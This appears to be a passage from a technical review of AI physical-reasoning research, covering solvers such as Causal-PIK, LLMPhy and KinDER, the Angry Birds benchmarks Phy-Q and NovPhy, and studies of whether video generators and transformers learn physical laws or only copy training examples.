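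Causal-PIK beat SSUP on Virtual Tools, but Parés-Morlans and colleagues had trained its motion model on ten variations of each of the 20 test levels, so the designs were not new to it. SSUP does not train on levels at all. On PHYRE, where the test templates were unfamiliar, Causal-PIK did no better than RPIN's own solver, which scored 42.2. With a limit of ten attempts on PHYRE, Causal-PIK scored 24.8, below the volunteers' 36.6.

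The Causal-PIK paper also tests how poor learned predictions affect the solver. On unfamiliar PHYRE templates, the motion model's error was 19.3, compared with 3.56 after training on the test templates. Yet the better predictions raised AUCCESS only from 41.6 to 45. RPIN's own solver, by contrast, scored twice as high on familiar templates as on unfamiliar ones. Causal-PIK depends less on familiarity because it needs only a rough idea of which way the first collision will push things. It also gains little from familiarity, and its search seems to be what limits its score on PHYRE. The test changed only the learned model, so it does not show how well Causal-PIK would work with an inaccurate physics engine.

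### Language models that set up the simulator

A physics engine needs the mass, friction and position of every object to make predictions. The game supplied these values to SSUP. In *LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2024), a large language model, a network trained mainly on text, worked out these values by writing code for the engine.

Their main test, TraySim, shows a video in which a moving block hits a tray of bottles and glasses. The solver then sees a picture of a different arrangement of the same kinds of objects and has to say which will stay upright after a new push. LLMPhy takes three steps:

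1. The language model writes a short program containing guesses for the friction, stiffness, damping and inertia of each kind of object. The engine runs it, and the model receives the difference between the simulated and observed paths. It then revises its guesses, up to 30 times.
2. A model that can also read images writes a program that recreates the new arrangement, and improves it up to five times by comparing the two pictures.
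3. The engine runs the recreated scene with the estimated values, and the final positions give the answer.

The program gives each number a name, such as "sliding friction". The language model can therefore apply what it has learned from text, for instance that if an object slid when it should have tipped over, its friction is too low. Standard optimisation methods receive only unnamed numbers and an error.

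| Source of physical values | Source of layout | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o answers from the images, no engine) | None | 32.1 |
| Random | True layout | 50.8 |
| CMA-ES, a standard optimiser | True layout | 75.8 |
| Language model (Phi-4) | True layout | 79.8 |
| CMA-ES | GPT-4o | 59.7 |
| Language model (o1-mini) | GPT-4o | 62.0 |
| Language model (o3-mini) | GPT-4.1 | 66.3 |
| True values | GPT-4.1 | 68.3 |

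The engine accounts for most of the improvement. GPT-4o scored 32 per cent when it answered directly, and solvers that used it only to read the layout scored about 60. Six human volunteers scored 54. Random physical values reduced accuracy to 51 per cent, even with every object in the right place.

Part of the language model's lead over the standard optimiser, 66 to 60 per cent, came from using a better image model. With the same image model, the lead is only about two points. Reading the scene was harder than estimating physical values. Perfect physical values would have raised the best score by just two points, whereas solvers given the true layout reached nearly 80 per cent. GPT-4.1 read scenes better than GPT-4o, so newer image models may well close some of the gap.

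Cherian and colleagues also filmed a robot pushing a tray of boxes and used the physical values estimated from one video to predict pushes at other speeds. LLMPhy's predictions transferred better than those of the standard optimisers, but its mass estimates were too low, at 8.7 and 12 grams for a box that weighed about 18. Different combinations of mass, friction and stiffness can produce nearly the same motion, so a simulation that matches one video can still mispredict another.

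The physical laws come from the engineers who wrote the engine, and Cherian and colleagues note that LLMPhy depends heavily on how faithfully the engine simulates the real world. Robotics researchers have long struggled with this problem, which they call the reality gap. According to Davis and colleagues, simulated robots often behave very differently from real ones, and comparisons of leading engines have found that each is unreliable in some area. LLMPhy also needs far more computing power than ordinary optimisers.

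Other systems divide the work between model and engine differently. Cherian and colleagues describe Mind's Eye, in which a language model runs an experiment in a physics engine and uses the result to answer a question. In a 2024 system by Ma and colleagues, the language model writes the mathematical expressions for a physical system, and a simulator fits their parameters to data. Because the language model supplies some of the physical laws, errors in the physics can come from it as well as from the engine.

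### Planners and learned policies on the same tasks

In *KinDER*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared learned physical knowledge with explicit physical knowledge on simulated robots. They tested 13 methods on eight tasks, including pressing a button with a stick, packing a shelf and pulling an object out with a hook.

Two of the methods choose actions by predicting the results of many candidate sequences. They differ mainly in whether the predictions come from the true simulator or from a neural network trained on demonstrations. The success rate over the eight tasks averaged 32 per cent with the simulator and 8 per cent with the learned model. The simulator helped on the four easier tasks, but both methods failed completely on the other four. Accurate predictions were again not enough when the search was long. Planning with the simulator was also slow, taking 381 seconds per episode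 on a task with one obstacle.

The best average, 57 per cent, came from a planner with hand-written skills, such as picking up an object, and hand-written concepts, such as one object being on another. It solved the shelf task every time, while no learned policy solved it more than 13 per cent of the time. The planner first searches for a sequence of skills and then for the exact movements. This is close to qualitative physics, an older approach that uses rules to narrow the possibilities before calculating in detail.

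But this planner succeeded only 1 per cent of the time on the hook task, where the robot has to drag an object out from among five obstacles. The only method that did reasonably well there, at 43 per cent, was a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. It had already been trained on a large body of other robot data, and Huang and colleagues trained it further on about 100 demonstrations of the task. The model also beat the planner by 50 per cent to 8 on the obstacle task, in which the robot can push things aside while holding something else. The planner's skills were written for picking and placing and leave out such pushes, so it cannot find solutions that depend on them.

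Huang and colleagues also tested some methods with more objects than usual. On the obstacle task, the vision-language-action model was trained with one obstacle, and its success rate fell only from 50 to 40 per cent when there were three. On the button task, the hand-built planner succeeded 99 per cent of the time with one button, 26 per cent with three and never with ten. Its rules were still correct with ten buttons, but there were too many possible plans to search.

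## Angry Birds tests of physical rules and of changed physics: Phy-Q and NovPhy

PHYRE's held-out templates may require a physical rule that none of its training puzzles required. To avoid this, *Phy-Q* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) sorts its puzzles by the physical rule that solves them. The puzzles are levels of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

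They wanted tasks that a player could solve by understanding a rule, without predicting motion accurately. Xue (2024), whose doctoral thesis *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments* covers the project, says this was because people's own predictions of motion seem inaccurate. This design makes Phy-Q closer than PHYRE to a test of qualitative physical reasoning.

### One rule in different scenes

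Phy-Q runs on a research copy of Angry Birds. Each level contains fixed platforms and movable blocks of wood, ice or stone. Objects lose health points in collisions and disappear when they have none left. The player chooses how far and in which direction to pull back the slingshot. Some birds have a power, such as splitting into three, which the player triggers by tapping the bird in flight. The player passes a level by destroying every pig with the birds provided. Unlike a PHYRE attempt, a level can therefore require several actions in the right order.

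The benchmark has 15 scenarios, each with its own rule. In two of them, the player only has to hit the pig directly, once or several times. In four, something has to roll, fall, slide or bounce into the pig. Another four depend on differences in weight, height, width or shape. The other five require more planning:

- finding the weak point of a structure
- clearing a path
- timing a second shot
- using a bird's power at the right moment
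- making a shot that destroys fewer pigs now but leaves the rest within reach

Each scenario has two to eight templates, 75 in all, and each template has 100 tasks. The tasks vary the positions of the objects and add random objects as distractions.

Two templates from the rolling scenario use the same rule, that a round object can roll along a surface to a target. In the first, an obstacle is in the bird's way to the pig, so the player fires the bird at a round block on a flat surface, and the block rolls into the pig. In the second, no direct shot can reach the pig, so the bird itself has to land on a flat surface and roll to it. A network that had learned how round objects move along surfaces could solve both templates, while one that had only learned to hit the round block would aim at the wrong thing in the second.

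### Local and broad generalisation

Phy-Q has two tests. Local generalisation is Phy-Q's name for within-template generalisation. Xue and colleagues trained a network on 80 tasks from a template, tested it on the other 20, and repeated this for all 75 templates. Broad generalisation is success on new templates from a scenario used in training. For this test, they trained a network on some of a scenario's templates and tested it on the others. The rolling scenario divides as follows:

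| Training templates | Test templates |
|---|---|
| Bird rolls down a ramp to a pig that no direct shot can reach | Bird rolls along a flat surface to a pig that no direct shot can reach |
| Round block rolls along a flat surface to a pig behind an obstacle | Round block rolls to a pig that no direct shot can reach |
| Round block rolls down a ramp to a pig behind an obstacle | Round block rolls down a ramp to a pig that no direct shot can reach |

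A failure in the broad test is easier to interpret than one in PHYRE's cross-template test, because the network has always trained on puzzles that the same rule solves. In the rolling scenario, the test templates also recombine parts of the training templates. The first combines the rolling bird from one with the flat surface from another.

A network trains on only one to four templates per scenario, compared with 20 in PHYRE, so it has little basis for separating the rule from other features the training templates share. The broad test is easier than PHYRE's in another respect, because each network trains on a single scenario and doesn't have to identify which of the 15 rules applies.

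### Scoring agents against people

The Phy-Q score compares an agent, meaning a program that plays the game, with human players. It uses only the results of the broad test and leaves out the two scenarios that need nothing more than direct hits. For each of the other 13 scenarios, let P be the agent's pass rate, H the average human pass rate and σ the standard deviation of the human pass rates. The agent's average distance from human performance is

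Z = (1/13) Σ (P − H)/σ

and its score is

Phy-Q = 100 + 100 · Z/|Z_random|

where Z_random is the value of Z for an agent that shoots at random. The average person therefore scores 100 and the random agent scores 0. One human standard deviation is worth 13.58 points, so the random agent is more than seven standard deviations below the average person.

Dividing by σ gives more weight to scenarios in which people perform similarly. Raising the pass rate by ten percentage points adds two standard deviations if σ is 5 points, but half of one if σ is 20. Two agents with similar pass rates can therefore have quite different scores.

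### Learned and hand-written players

Xue and colleagues tested four learning agents, all variants of DQN. Two received screenshots, and the other two received a map showing the type of object at each position. One agent in each pair had a relational module, a component that compares the parts of a scene with one another. They also tried the policy learners PPO and A2C, but neither learned a good policy in a reasonable time, much as had happened with PHYRE.

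They compared these networks with four hand-written agents from AIBIRDS, an annual competition for programs that play Angry Birds. Bambirds chooses among nine strategies, including starting a domino effect and hitting blocks that support heavy objects. Eagle's Wing and Datalab choose among fewer strategies, and Pig Shooter only fires at pigs. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

| Player | Local test | Broad test |
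|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 82.9 |
| Eagle's Wing (hand-written) | 13.7 | 20.0 |
| Datalab (hand-written) | 14.8 | 18.8 |
| Bambirds (hand-written) | 15.4 | 17.8 |
| Pig Shooter (hand-written) | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Relational DQN, object map | 32.2 | 14.1 |
| DQN, object map | 33.5 | 12.1 |
| DQN, screenshot | 24.9 | 10.0 |
| Relational DQN, screenshot | 23.9 | 9.0 |
| Random | 3.4 | 4.3 |

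On familiar templates, the networks passed about twice as many tasks as the best hand-written agents. On new templates, their pass rates fell by more than half, and the three competition winners did better. The hand-written agents, which are not trained, did slightly better on the new templates than on the familiar ones, so the new templates were not harder overall. Xue and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned statistical patterns that did not carry over. They also write that every hand-written agent beat every network in the broad test, but in their results the relational DQN with an object map beat the hand-written Pig Shooter.

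Much of the hand-written agents' lead comes from direct shots. Without the two direct-hit scenarios, Eagle's Wing's pass rate in the broad test falls from 20.0 to 11.4 per cent, though it is still the highest. These averages imply that it passed about 76 per cent of the tasks in those two scenarios. On the Phy-Q score, which excludes both scenarios, Bambirds gets 14, Eagle's Wing 12, Datalab 7 and Pig Shooter −2. Two of the networks score higher than Datalab.

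The hand-written strategies helped when they matched the scenario. Datalab and Eagle's Wing have a strategy for round objects, and they did best at rolling. Bambirds did best at falling and at clearing paths, because it analyses how blocks and pigs are arranged and has a rule for attacking the blocks that protect a pig. So an explicit rule can work on templates its author never saw, but these agents had rules for only a few of the scenarios.

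The networks' results are weaker evidence about what neural networks can learn, because the networks had little training. In the local test, each one had at most about 1,600 plays on a template (16 rounds of about 100), whereas PHYRE's DQN had the results of 100,000 placements for every training task. The networks could also choose only from 180 launch angles, with the slingshot at full stretch. As Xue and colleagues describe it, this leaves out the tap that triggers a bird's power, so the networks may have been unable to carry out the right solution in some tasks.

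Both networks did better with the object map than with screenshots, so Melnik and colleagues infer that extracting information from the image is a considerable challenge in Phy-Q. But the map did not close the gap between the two tests. Even with it, the plain DQN's pass rate fell by almost two thirds on new templates.

The human results come from 20 volunteers, none of them experienced players, who had up to five attempts at each task. They could see the bird's path displayed, so they did not need to aim precisely. They solved nearly every task, averaging 1.86 attempts and 24 seconds of thought per task. They found it hardest to choose shots that helped only later.

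The human pass rate of 82.9 per cent is about four times the best agent's, but the scoring somewhat favoured people. A person who passed a task at the first attempt got 100 per cent for it, and one who needed all five attempts still got 20 per cent, whereas an agent got nothing for a failed attempt. The share of tasks that people solved at the first attempt would be a fairer comparison, and it must be lower than 82.9 per cent.

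### Changing the physics after training

Phy-Q keeps the laws of the game constant. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, tests what happens when something changes after training. It combines eight kinds of change, called novelties, with five of Phy-Q's scenarios: single force, multiple forces, rolling, falling and sliding. Each of the 40 combinations has one template with the novelty and a matching one without it.

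The changed tasks in NovPhy are designed so that a player must deal with the novelty to solve them, and their solutions differ from those of the paired normal tasks. With gravity inverted, for example, a ball rolls up a ramp instead of down it. An agent that keeps playing as before will therefore usually fail. This failure is weak evidence about the agent's physical knowledge, and how quickly it recovers is more informative.

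A trial starts with between one and 40 normal tasks and then switches to 40 changed ones. The learning agents train on the normal template beforehand, and every agent returns to its original state before the next trial. Gamage and colleagues use four measures:

- **Correctly detected trials:** the share of trials in which the player reports a novelty after the switch and never before it.
- **Detection delay:** the average number of changed tasks the player needs to detect the novelty, counting the task in which it does so.
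- **Asymptotic performance:** the pass rate near the end of the changed tasks, which for agents means the last 20.
- **Area under the success curve:** the pass rate over all the changed tasks.

An agent that failed the first ten changed tasks and passed the other 30 would have an asymptotic performance of 100 per cent and an area of 75 per cent. The area is lower because it includes the tasks the agent failed before it adapted.

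### Adapting to the change

The researchers tested three versions of a DQN. The first stayed fixed after training, and the second continued to train on the changed tasks. The third used NAPPING, a method that Xue, Nikonova and colleagues describe in *Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* (2023).

NAPPING replaces the trained network's actions only where they no longer work. It relies on the network's internal description of a scene, in which similar situations should lie close together. When an action fails, NAPPING marks off a region around that situation and tries other actions there until it finds a better one, which it then uses for any scene in the region. The NAPPING paper compares this with a driver whose brakes have weakened and who learns to brake earlier behind slow cars, without relearning how to drive.

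The table gives asymptotic performance as a percentage, averaged over the five scenarios. Eagle's Wing represents the hand-written agents.

| Novelty | People | DQN, unchanged | DQN, further training | DQN with NAPPING | Eagle's Wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 95 | 65 | 66 | 79 | 40 |
| A fan blows objects to the right | 85 | 6 | 21 | 73 | 5 |
| An upward air current gets stronger | 78 | 7 | 13 | 56 | 8 |
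| Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69 | 10 | 24 | 75 | 30 |
| The slingshot moves to the right-hand side | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravity pulls upwards | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 78 | 7 | 9 | 45 | 9 |
| A storm starts after the first bird has gone | 76 | 27 | 21 | 21 | 12 |

Averaged over all eight novelties, people reached 84 per cent, the DQN with NAPPING 44, the DQN with ordinary further training 19, the unchanged DQN 15, and Eagle's Wing 13. Ordinary further training raised the DQN only to about the level of a much simpler program, which averaged 18 per cent by trying combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one worked and then repeating it.

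NAPPING helped with five of the eight novelties. It did not help with the storm, where the player has to use up the first bird to start the wind, which then carries the object hit by the second bird. With inverted gravity and the moved slingshot, all the trained and hand-written agents failed almost completely. Gamage and colleagues trace this to the agents' reliance on a trajectory planner, a tool that continued to calculate shots at a chosen target as if conditions were normal. With inverted gravity, the random agent, which doesn't use the planner, had the highest pass rate of all 11 agents, at 3 per cent.

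These two failures therefore reveal little about what the networks had learned. The planner encodes explicit physical knowledge that was correct in the normal game. A programmer could easily have updated the planner, but the agents could not.

The 47 human participants adapted much faster. Each had only four changed tasks per trial, and their asymptotic performance is the pass rate on the last two. The DQN with NAPPING did slightly better than people on tasks with magnetic blocks, but it had 40 changed tasks to learn from. People did worst when a novelty required a very accurate shot, which suggests that they were limited more by their aim than by their understanding.

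People also detected 96 per cent of the novelties correctly, nearly always in the first changed task. The best hand-written agents managed about 45 per cent. These agents could detect a novelty only through a change in their pass rate, whereas people could often see a new object or its strange behaviour. The learning agents did not take this test because the researchers told them when the change occurred. People did not always need to notice a change to adapt to it. When a stronger air current required only a small adjustment of aim, they adapted about equally well whether or not they reported the change.

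Gamage and colleagues did not combine changed physics with new templates, reasoning that learning agents already struggled with broad generalisation. All the recoveries in the table therefore occurred on familiar templates.

### How old the agents are

The agents in both tests are old by the standards of the field. The hand-written agents won their competitions between 2014 and 2019, and the networks use designs published between 2015 and 2018. The most recent part is NAPPING, from 2023. Xue repeats the Phy-Q results unchanged in 2024, and no newer agent seems to have a published score on either benchmark. Later work has used other versions of the game. For example, *DeepPHY* tests vision-language models on 34 of the original levels.

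*Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) presents Hydra, a later planner that searches for good shots using a fuller explicit model of the game's physics. It beat Eagle's Wing and the other comparison agents on all the simple levels, where accurate shots matter most, but lost to them on the complex ones. According to Xue, Nikonova and colleagues, Hydra can also detect when its model no longer fits the game and try to diagnose the fault. The agents in NovPhy failed under inverted gravity because they had no way to correct their physics, so it would be a good test of this ability.

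## Video generators trained on simulated motion

A video generator receives a picture or the opening frames of a scene and produces the frames that follow. It is a kind of forward model, but developers usually train it on far more footage than any PHYRE solver had. OpenAI suggested in its 2024 report on Sora that such models could become simulators of the physical world as they grow. If so, the PHYRE networks may have done poorly on unfamiliar templates only because they were too small and had too little data.

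In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether scale is enough for video generators to generalise physical reasoning to unseen scenarios. They trained their generators from scratch on simulated videos, so they knew what the training data contained. Only the companies that make ready-made generators know exactly what footage they used, and a correct prediction is little evidence of generalisation if that footage included a similar clip.

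### Three simple motions

The videos came from Box2D, the physics engine behind PHYRE, and showed three kinds of event:

- **Uniform motion:** a ball moves horizontally at constant speed.
- **Collision:** two balls of different sizes and speeds meet head-on and bounce apart without losing energy.
- **Parabolic motion:** a ball starts with a horizontal speed and falls under gravity.

Each video has 32 frames and lasts 3.2 seconds. The generator receives the first three frames, which show how fast each ball is moving, and produces the rest. All the balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass. These three frames therefore contain everything needed to predict the rest.

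The generators follow Sora's general design. An encoder compresses the video, a diffusion model turns random noise into a compressed version of the missing frames, and a decoder turns the result back into pictures. Kang and colleagues used an encoder and decoder already trained on ordinary images and videos, and trained only the diffusion model on the simulated motion. They trained versions with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million weights on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos of each kind of event.

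To measure the results, a program finds each ball's centre by averaging the positions of all the pixels of its colour. The change in the centre from one frame to the next gives the velocity. If v is the velocity in the generated video and v* is the simulator's, the error is

e = (1/NT) Σ |v − v*|

where the sum runs over N balls and T usable frames. The simulator's own videos of uniform motion score 0.010 by this method instead of zero, because a ball's centre is hard to locate exactly in a picture made of pixels. Compressing and decompressing those videos raises the error only to 0.0105, so the encoder could not have caused any large error.

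In training, the balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in a world ten units wide. The out-of-distribution tests changed the radius (to 0.3 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 2.0), the speed (to 0 to 0.8, or 4.5 to 6.0), or both.

### Inside and outside the training range

Within the training range, the predictions became almost perfect. On uniform motion, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest generator trained on the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-weight generator trained on the most. The table compares errors inside and outside the range for uniform motion, including those of Stable Video Diffusion, an openly available generator that Kang and colleagues trained further on the same task.

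| Generator | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5 million weights, 3 million videos | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| 310 million weights, 3 million videos | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, trained further | 0.051 | 0.908 |
| Simulator's own videos | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The 310-million-weight generator's error was about 36 times as large outside the training range as inside it. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. The 89.5-million-weight generator had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A 456-million-weight version did no better. Results for collisions and parabolic motion followed the same pattern.

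The failure is especially clear in uniform motion, because the rule is simply that the ball's speed stays constant. A generator that had learned this rule would handle a speed of 6 as easily as a speed of 4.

Other kinds of information did not help either. In the collision task, the researchers gave some generators the balls' starting states in numbers or words as well as pictures. This made little difference inside the training range, but outside it, numbers made the errors slightly larger and words made them much larger. Stable Video Diffusion, which had been trained on a large collection of internet videos, made larger errors both inside and outside the range. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between those videos and their own plain scenes.

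### New combinations of PHYRE objects

The third test measured combinatorial generalisation in PHYRE's simulator. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as a jar, a standing stick, a movable bar or a group of fixed black balls. Each of the 70 possible combinations was a template for 100,000 videos with varied sizes and positions. Kang and colleagues kept 10 templates for testing and trained the generators on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. They gave the generators only the first frame, since every object starts at rest.

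Velocities were hard to measure in these crowded scenes, so ten people watched the generated videos and judged by intuition whether each obeyed the laws of physics. The table gives the percentage of videos they judged physically wrong.

| Generator | Training templates | Wrong on familiar templates | Wrong on new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million weights | 6 | 3 | 67 |
| 456 million weights | 30 | 3 | 18 |
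| 456 million weights | 60 | 2 | 10 |
| 89.5 million weights | 60 | 3 | 24 |

Scale helped here. Increasing the number of training templates from 6 to 60 cut the share of wrong videos on new templates from 67 to 10 per cent, and the larger generator made fewer than half as many errors as the smaller one.

The number of different videos also grew tenfold, from 0.6 to 6 million, so the test does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of volume. Variety is the more likely cause, because all the generators trained for the same number of steps and the one trained on six templates was already right 97 per cent of the time on those six. There were few errors left for more videos of the same templates to correct.

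The extra templates may have helped by showing the generator more combinations of object kinds. The six templates in the smallest set include every pair of kinds at least once. But there are 56 possible groups of three, and each template contains only four of these groups, so six templates cover at most 24. With 60 of the 70 templates in training, nearly every group of three must have appeared. The test templates were the same each time, so they contained far fewer new combinations for the generator trained on 60 templates.

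The human judgements also measure plausibility, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. With 60 training templates, people judged only 10 per cent of the videos on new templates to be wrong. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the simulator, however, the generator scored 32.4 decibels on familiar templates and 27.3 on new ones, with roughly three times the squared error on the new ones. Some of these errors are hard to avoid, because whether a ball fits through a gap can depend on a difference of one pixel. The generator may then produce a believable video of the wrong outcome, which would mislead a PHYRE solver that relied on it.

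Most of the videos that people rejected contained cruder mistakes. In one, a grey ball disappeared. In others, a rigid bar broke when a ball touched it and then became whole again, or a ball passed through a bar.

### Copying the nearest example

Kang and colleagues argue that their generators imitate similar training examples instead of applying a general rule. Their first evidence comes from a generator trained only on balls with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a speed in between, the generated ball often sped up or slowed down towards one of the two training ranges. With a narrower gap between the two ranges, the generator reproduced most of the missing speeds correctly. Adding a few of the middle speeds back to the training data also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed at 200,000.

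Collisions gave a similar result. The researchers treated the speeds of the two balls as a point on a plane and removed square regions of that plane from the training data. Errors were small where training examples surrounded the missing region and large beyond the outer edge of the examples. PhysNet had shown the same tendency with the heights of block towers.

A generator can succeed in both of these tests by blending nearby examples, so interpolation is weak evidence that it has learned a law. Another experiment showed that adding irrelevant training examples could make a generator worse. One generator was trained only on videos of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and a second was also trained on mirror images of those videos. Both were tested on slower balls moving right. The first generator made the balls move too fast. The second sometimes made them turn round and move left,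 although nothing in the scene would cause this. A slow ball hardly changes position over three frames, which may be why videos of leftward motion were a close match.

The researchers then tested which features matter most when the generator matches a new scene to its training examples. They trained a generator on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames with the colours swapped. In all 1,400 test cases, the blue ball turned into a blue square and the red square turned into a red ball. Comparing other pairs of features in the same way gave an order of priority: colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. When two features conflicted, the generator tended to keep the one higher in this order and change the other to fit its training examples.

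The order probably reflects how many pixels each change affects. Turning a ball into a square alters only the corners, while changing its colour alters the whole object. To test this, Kang and colleagues replaced the squares with rings, so that changing shape would also alter many pixels. The preference for colour disappeared, and a red ring could turn into either a red ball or a blue ring. Velocity, which matters most to the physics, comes third because the training objective only measures how closely the frames match.

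The generators did more than copy their training examples. When size and velocity varied over a continuous range, they usually preserved both in new combinations. One generator, trained on videos in which either a blue square moved or a red ball bounced off a wall, correctly generated a scene in which both happened at once. But when the training videos of bouncing never included a red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision. How the generators handled an event thus depended partly on which objects they had seen in it.

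For PHYRE, this suggests that more templates would improve cross-template scores, since the 20 training templates per fold cover few of the ways in which PHYRE's objects can interact. Lange and colleagues had suspected the same about their motion model. But the improvement would come from covering more combinations, and a solver could still fail on a puzzle that depends on an interaction missing from every training template. Learning a law would remove the need for this coverage, but the generators in the first test were trained on millions of examples of the simplest law of motion and did not learn it in a form that worked at other speeds. Kang and colleagues did not use their generators to choose placements, so how much a solver would gain is unknown.

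### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict well on entirely new cases without using the law behind them. Kepler predicted the positions of the planets by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton's law of gravity explained those ellipses and also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

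A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their positions so far. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then trained the network a little further on a different task. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

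F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already tracks masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn to output the force. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in orbits from our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its outputs. In one sample of solar systems, the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, none of them close to Newton's. When the search was run on a comparison model that received the true masses and positions, it found the correct law every time, so the data and the search program were adequate.

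Networks trained on the board game Othello behaved similarly. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but its board frequently allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. The network had stored about as much as it needed to predict the next move. A method that works for predicting orbits can likewise be useless for a task that needs the force.

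### How training choices change the outcome

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that three changes to the training can lead a transformer to represent Newtonian force. The first is to give the network positions as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word. Their network therefore started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned how they were arranged.

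With ordinary numbers, small errors built up quickly, and predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to continue from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than a network that used bins.

The third change limited how much of the past the network could use. In Newtonian mechanics, the next position depends on the current and previous ones. For a short time step Δt,

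rₙ₊₁ ≈ 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ + aₙ(Δt)²

where rₙ is the planet's current position and aₙ is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion at constant velocity, and the last adds the effect of the force.

Liu and colleagues then tested how accurately a linear formula could predict various quantities from the network's internal activity. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect match.

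| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when given 100 past positions, but calculated something very close to the force when given two. Vafa and colleagues' negative result therefore depends partly on how they trained their network and does not apply to transformers in general.

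But the reply does not show that the network can use the force for anything else. Given two positions, the network needs only the acceleration to complete the equation, so any network that predicts accurately must calculate something like it. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test in which the network is trained further on a new task. They speculate that a network with a Newtonian representation would generalise far beyond its training data.

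The network with the longer history also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method. The researchers obtained Newton's method by using a fact about mechanics to choose the network's input. This choice is unlikely to be enough for PHYRE, where forward models already predict each state from the most recent ones but do not improve the solvers' performance on unfamiliar templates.

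### Pretrained generators and a swinging lamp

The strongest evidence against simple copying comes from a November 2026 experiment with newer generators. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They took six generators already trained on general footage, added a small number of adjustable weights, and trained those weights on 5,206 videos of swinging lamps. The generators received a picture of the lamp and a record of the ceiling's motion. Training compared their output only with the correct videos and included no term for physical laws.

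Before this training, none of the six generators could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, the best one, Wan2.2, placed the lamp within 19 millimetres (less than one pixel) on average in cases it had not trained on. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through, which never happened in training, it responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

They then looked for an effect that is barely visible in the training videos. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. If θ is the largest angle in radians and T₀ is the period for very small swings, the period is approximately

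T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16)

A pendulum's period grows by about 7 per cent as the width of its swing increases from 10 to 60 degrees. Only 1 per cent of the two-second training clips contained swings wider than 45 degrees, but five of the six generators reproduced the effect after receiving two seconds of a physically accurate swing. The effect largely remained when the researchers replaced those two seconds with a swing whose period did not depend on its width, so the generators could not have copied the period from the opening frames.

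The generators also went beyond the training range, which covered lamps with effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. The tests included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A generator that copied the nearest example would make a 1.76-metre lamp swing like a 1.51-metre one. In every test, three of the generators produced motion that matched a length below 0.81 metres for the shorter lamp and above 1.51 metres for the longer one. A fourth did so in at least 33 of 36 tests. Wan2.2's typical error was at most 6.3 per cent, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 per cent away.

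Pretraining on general footage seems to have made the difference. Li and colleagues trained two other networks on the same lamp videos without this pretraining. These networks had about half Wan2.2's error on ordinary cases and reproduced the longer period of wide swings, but they went beyond the training lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests. When a scene contained three hanging objects, they merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained generators kept the objects separate.

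This fits the poor extrapolation of the generators Kang and colleagues trained from scratch, but it does not explain why the pretrained Stable Video Diffusion also failed. The newer generators may have learned more from their general footage, but the lamp test was also less demanding. A pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, so the longest test lamp took only about 8 per cent longer per swing than the longest one in training. The fastest balls in the earlier test moved 50 per cent faster than any in training.

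Some failures had more to do with the starting input than with the physical law. When HunyuanVideo received a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, it generated a lamp frozen in the air. When it received two seconds of true motion ending in the same position, the lamp swung correctly. Only Wan2.2 could reliably start a wide swing from a still picture, but it failed to show the longer period of a wide swing in one of four sets of runs. PHYRE gives a solver only a still picture, so the same weakness could hide what a generator has learned about motion.

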